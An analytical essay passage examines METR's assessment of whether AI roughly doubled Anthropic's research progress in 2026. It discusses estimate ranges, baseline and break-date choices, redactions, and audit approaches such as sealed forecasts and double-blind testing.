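For someone relying on the public evidence, 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore the most relevant of these ranges. The confidence interval treats one assumption about difficulty as correct, although its percentage makes it look more rigorous. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 still understates the uncertainty, because it includes only the central estimate under each assumption. If each of those estimates had the same relative error as the main one, the outer limits would be about 0.9 and 4.3. Those limits are extreme, since they combine the most extreme assumptions with the largest errors, but the lower one would mean no acceleration.

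The team's own judgement excludes the lowest values because it also draws on redacted evidence. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, but gave no probability for values between them. If 1.3 to 3 were an 80% interval with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a factor above two would be about 48%. The 95% interval from the index gives roughly 40%. These figures support METR's word "plausible", but not a definite claim that Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

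METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would distort a comparison that includes both. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the answer matters a great deal for a threshold of two.

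### The break date and the baseline

An acceleration ratio also depends on when the analyst thinks the pace changed. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year until January 2026 and then by 33 points a year until October. The table compares growth since each of three possible break dates with the earlier rate.

| Break date | Average growth since then | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25.8 points a year | 1.7 |
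| October 2025 | 28.5 points a year | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | 33 points a year | 2.2 |

The same data put the company above or below the threshold depending on the date chosen for the bend in the trend. An analyst who tries several dates and keeps the one with the sharpest bend will tend to overstate the acceleration. Testing each curve on results left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did, makes it harder to pick a date for the result it gives. Anthropic's data since October 2025 cover only a year, so such a test would have few results to use yet.

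The estimate depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. METR acknowledged that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the increase look larger than it is. Suppose the index rose by 18 points a year in the first half of METR's baseline period and by 12 points a year in the second. A rate of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the average of 15, 1.6 times the rate in the faster half, and 2.4 times the rate in the slower half. Anthropic's July wording compares progress with the fastest extended rate, so 1.6 would be the relevant figure if the faster half covered three model generations.

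METR's baseline begins in March 2024, a month before Epoch AI's industry-wide index began to rise 90% faster. Starting the baseline earlier would lower the industry's old rate and so increase the ratio, but it may make less difference for Anthropic, whose pace picked up only in late 2025. If Anthropic was then catching up with OpenAI's training methods, as nostalgebraist suspects, part of the doubling can't continue indefinitely.

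### What the unreleased models changed

The rise in the index across Anthropic's public models could reflect a single jump. Mythos belongs to a larger model family than Opus, so its release might have raised the index once without changing the rate of progress afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this a valid reading of the public data. Adding the internal models made a single jump much less plausible and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

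Later models can distinguish the two explanations, which predict different gains. After a one-off jump, the index would return to gaining 15 points a year, or about 7 in six months. On the faster trend, it would gain 14 or 15 in six months. The assessment dates an unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so it can be placed on the same timeline as released models.

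However, a jump combined with a smaller acceleration also fits. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or about 25 index points a year, matched the data quite well. The past year's total gain would be the same as before, but the continuing rate would be well below double the earlier one. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add little evidence about the trend beyond what the public versions provide. This is one person's reading of a published graph, but it is hard to dismiss with so few models.

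A forecaster who extends the trend from all of last year's gain will predict that Anthropic reaches the next 50 points in 1.7 years. If they set the jump aside, they will predict 2 years, but will also have to estimate the chance of another jump.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. Brinsa describes this as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the judgement.

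The public evidence on AI's share consists mostly of what staff told METR. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

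A figure of 12 for individuals can be consistent with a figure of 2 for the company. Cotra starts from effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally contribute equally to its growth, and only efficiency speeds up, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding efficiency gains takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, efficiency progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find.

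Run in reverse, the same model implies that labour 12 times as productive would make efficiency gains √12, or about 3.5, times as fast, and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. But if labour matters less than computing power, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. The agreement between the polls and the index is encouraging but weak, because it depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

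AI's share of the speedup also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the observed rate is only 1.67 times the rate without AI. The July wording also requires double the rate expected without AI, which on a strict reading means 2.4 times the old rate. Anthropic qualifies on Cotra's looser reading, which requires only that the total rate has doubled and that AI is plausibly responsible. The policy separately requires that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to AI, which suggests that Anthropic also intended the looser reading, because the strict one would make that requirement redundant.

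### Access, control and redaction

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR had more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores.

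METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is important because readers at least know where evidence is missing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion. It also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

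Some evidence suggests that the team didn't simply find what it was looking for. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to be lenient.

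An earlier review shows that formal rights over publication are a poor guide to how much readers will learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it made no redactions. In the November assessment, METR saw far more, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

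Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

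The reason is a good one for some of the material, because describing which methods produced the largest efficiency gains would help competitors, and faster competitors would make the underlying danger worse. It is less convincing for a summary number, such as the error of Anthropic's past forecasts. The missing evidence matters most for predicting what happens next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster would want to know which bottlenecks METR considered and how close they were, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

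METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to weigh it, so full publication would not have produced agreement. But it would have let outside experts add their own interpretations, and the spread of their answers would have been a useful measure of uncertainty. Readers instead have one team's conclusion and know only that some of its members disagreed.

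### Checking an estimate without publishing secrets

Proposed audits of frontier AI are meant to give outsiders better evidence without revealing what a company wants to protect. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by Google and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. AVERI tested Gemini on questions that Google never saw, without access to the model's weights. Special hardware proved which software was running, and Google could hide only agreed parts of the code. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, and gave Google a confidential report. Google still controlled part of the system that these guarantees depend on, and neither organisation published a safety score.

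A test like this could have filled a gap in METR's assessment. METR could have run its own private tasks on Anthropic's unreleased models and checked whether the scores fit the faster trend, without Anthropic learning the tasks or METR obtaining the models. The test would not have helped METR estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, because that depends on staffing, experiments and computing budgets, which can't be determined by testing a model.

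In August, Anthropic could have sealed its private estimate by publishing a cryptographic hash of it and promising to reveal the text a year later. The text would need to include a long random string, because otherwise anyone could discover a whole-number percentage by hashing all 101 possibilities. The company would also have to announce how many forecasts it had sealed and open all of them, since a poor forecaster could look excellent by sealing ten and opening only the best two. Depositing the full texts, including the random strings, with a regulator or auditor would prevent this selective disclosure.

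Sealing can't show that the evidence was sound, and it gives no warning until the company opens the seal. The delay is a serious drawback when AI is speeding up research. If progress is twice as fast, a one-year seal hides two years of progress at the old pace.

A regulator with full access could act immediately. The EU's AI Office already receives companies' unredacted frameworks, and Mowshowitz argues that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full report. But access is useful only to people who can interpret what they see, and METR needed more than half a person-year to assess one question at one company. The public would also have to trust the regulator's judgement instead of METR's, although a regulator has legal powers and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for further access.

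| Method | What it could have checked in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review with redactions | Most of the estimate, including AI's share | Readers can't check the reviewer's reasoning |
| Double-blind test | Scores of unreleased models | Can't show why progress sped up |
| Sealed forecast | Whether Anthropic's private estimate proved accurate | Gives no warning until someone opens it |
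| Full access for a regulator | All of it | Needs expert staff, and the public still sees little |

The methods work best together. An outside tester could supply the scores, a regulator could see the internal records, and the company could give the regulator a sealed forecast to be scored later. Others could then judge how good the company's estimates are while its research methods stay secret.

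### What Anthropic could have said in August

None of these arrangements was necessary for a more informative public sentence in August. Anthropic could have written something like this, in which the two percentages are invented because it has published none:

> "Our central estimate is that AI has made our progress slightly less than twice as fast, and one leading indicator gives 1.97. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. We think there is about a 40% chance that we already exceed a factor of two, and a 70% chance that we will by the end of the year. Our best task-based tests have saturated, so this estimate relies on less direct evidence than our last one. Our policy also counts what we expect to happen, so we are treating the threshold as met."

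The statement contains no details of a training method or bottleneck. In November, Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of "around twice" along with its ranges, so it evidently didn't consider the ratio too sensitive to release. Readers could have scored both percentages later, once Anthropic had specified the index and the baseline. Anthropic might have chosen lower numbers and concluded that it did not yet expect a doubling, but readers could then have seen how close the decision was.

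The consequences in this case were probably small, because METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low and had begun its review two days before the risk report came out. But 88 days passed between that report and the declaration. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have made as much progress in that time as they used to make in almost six months.
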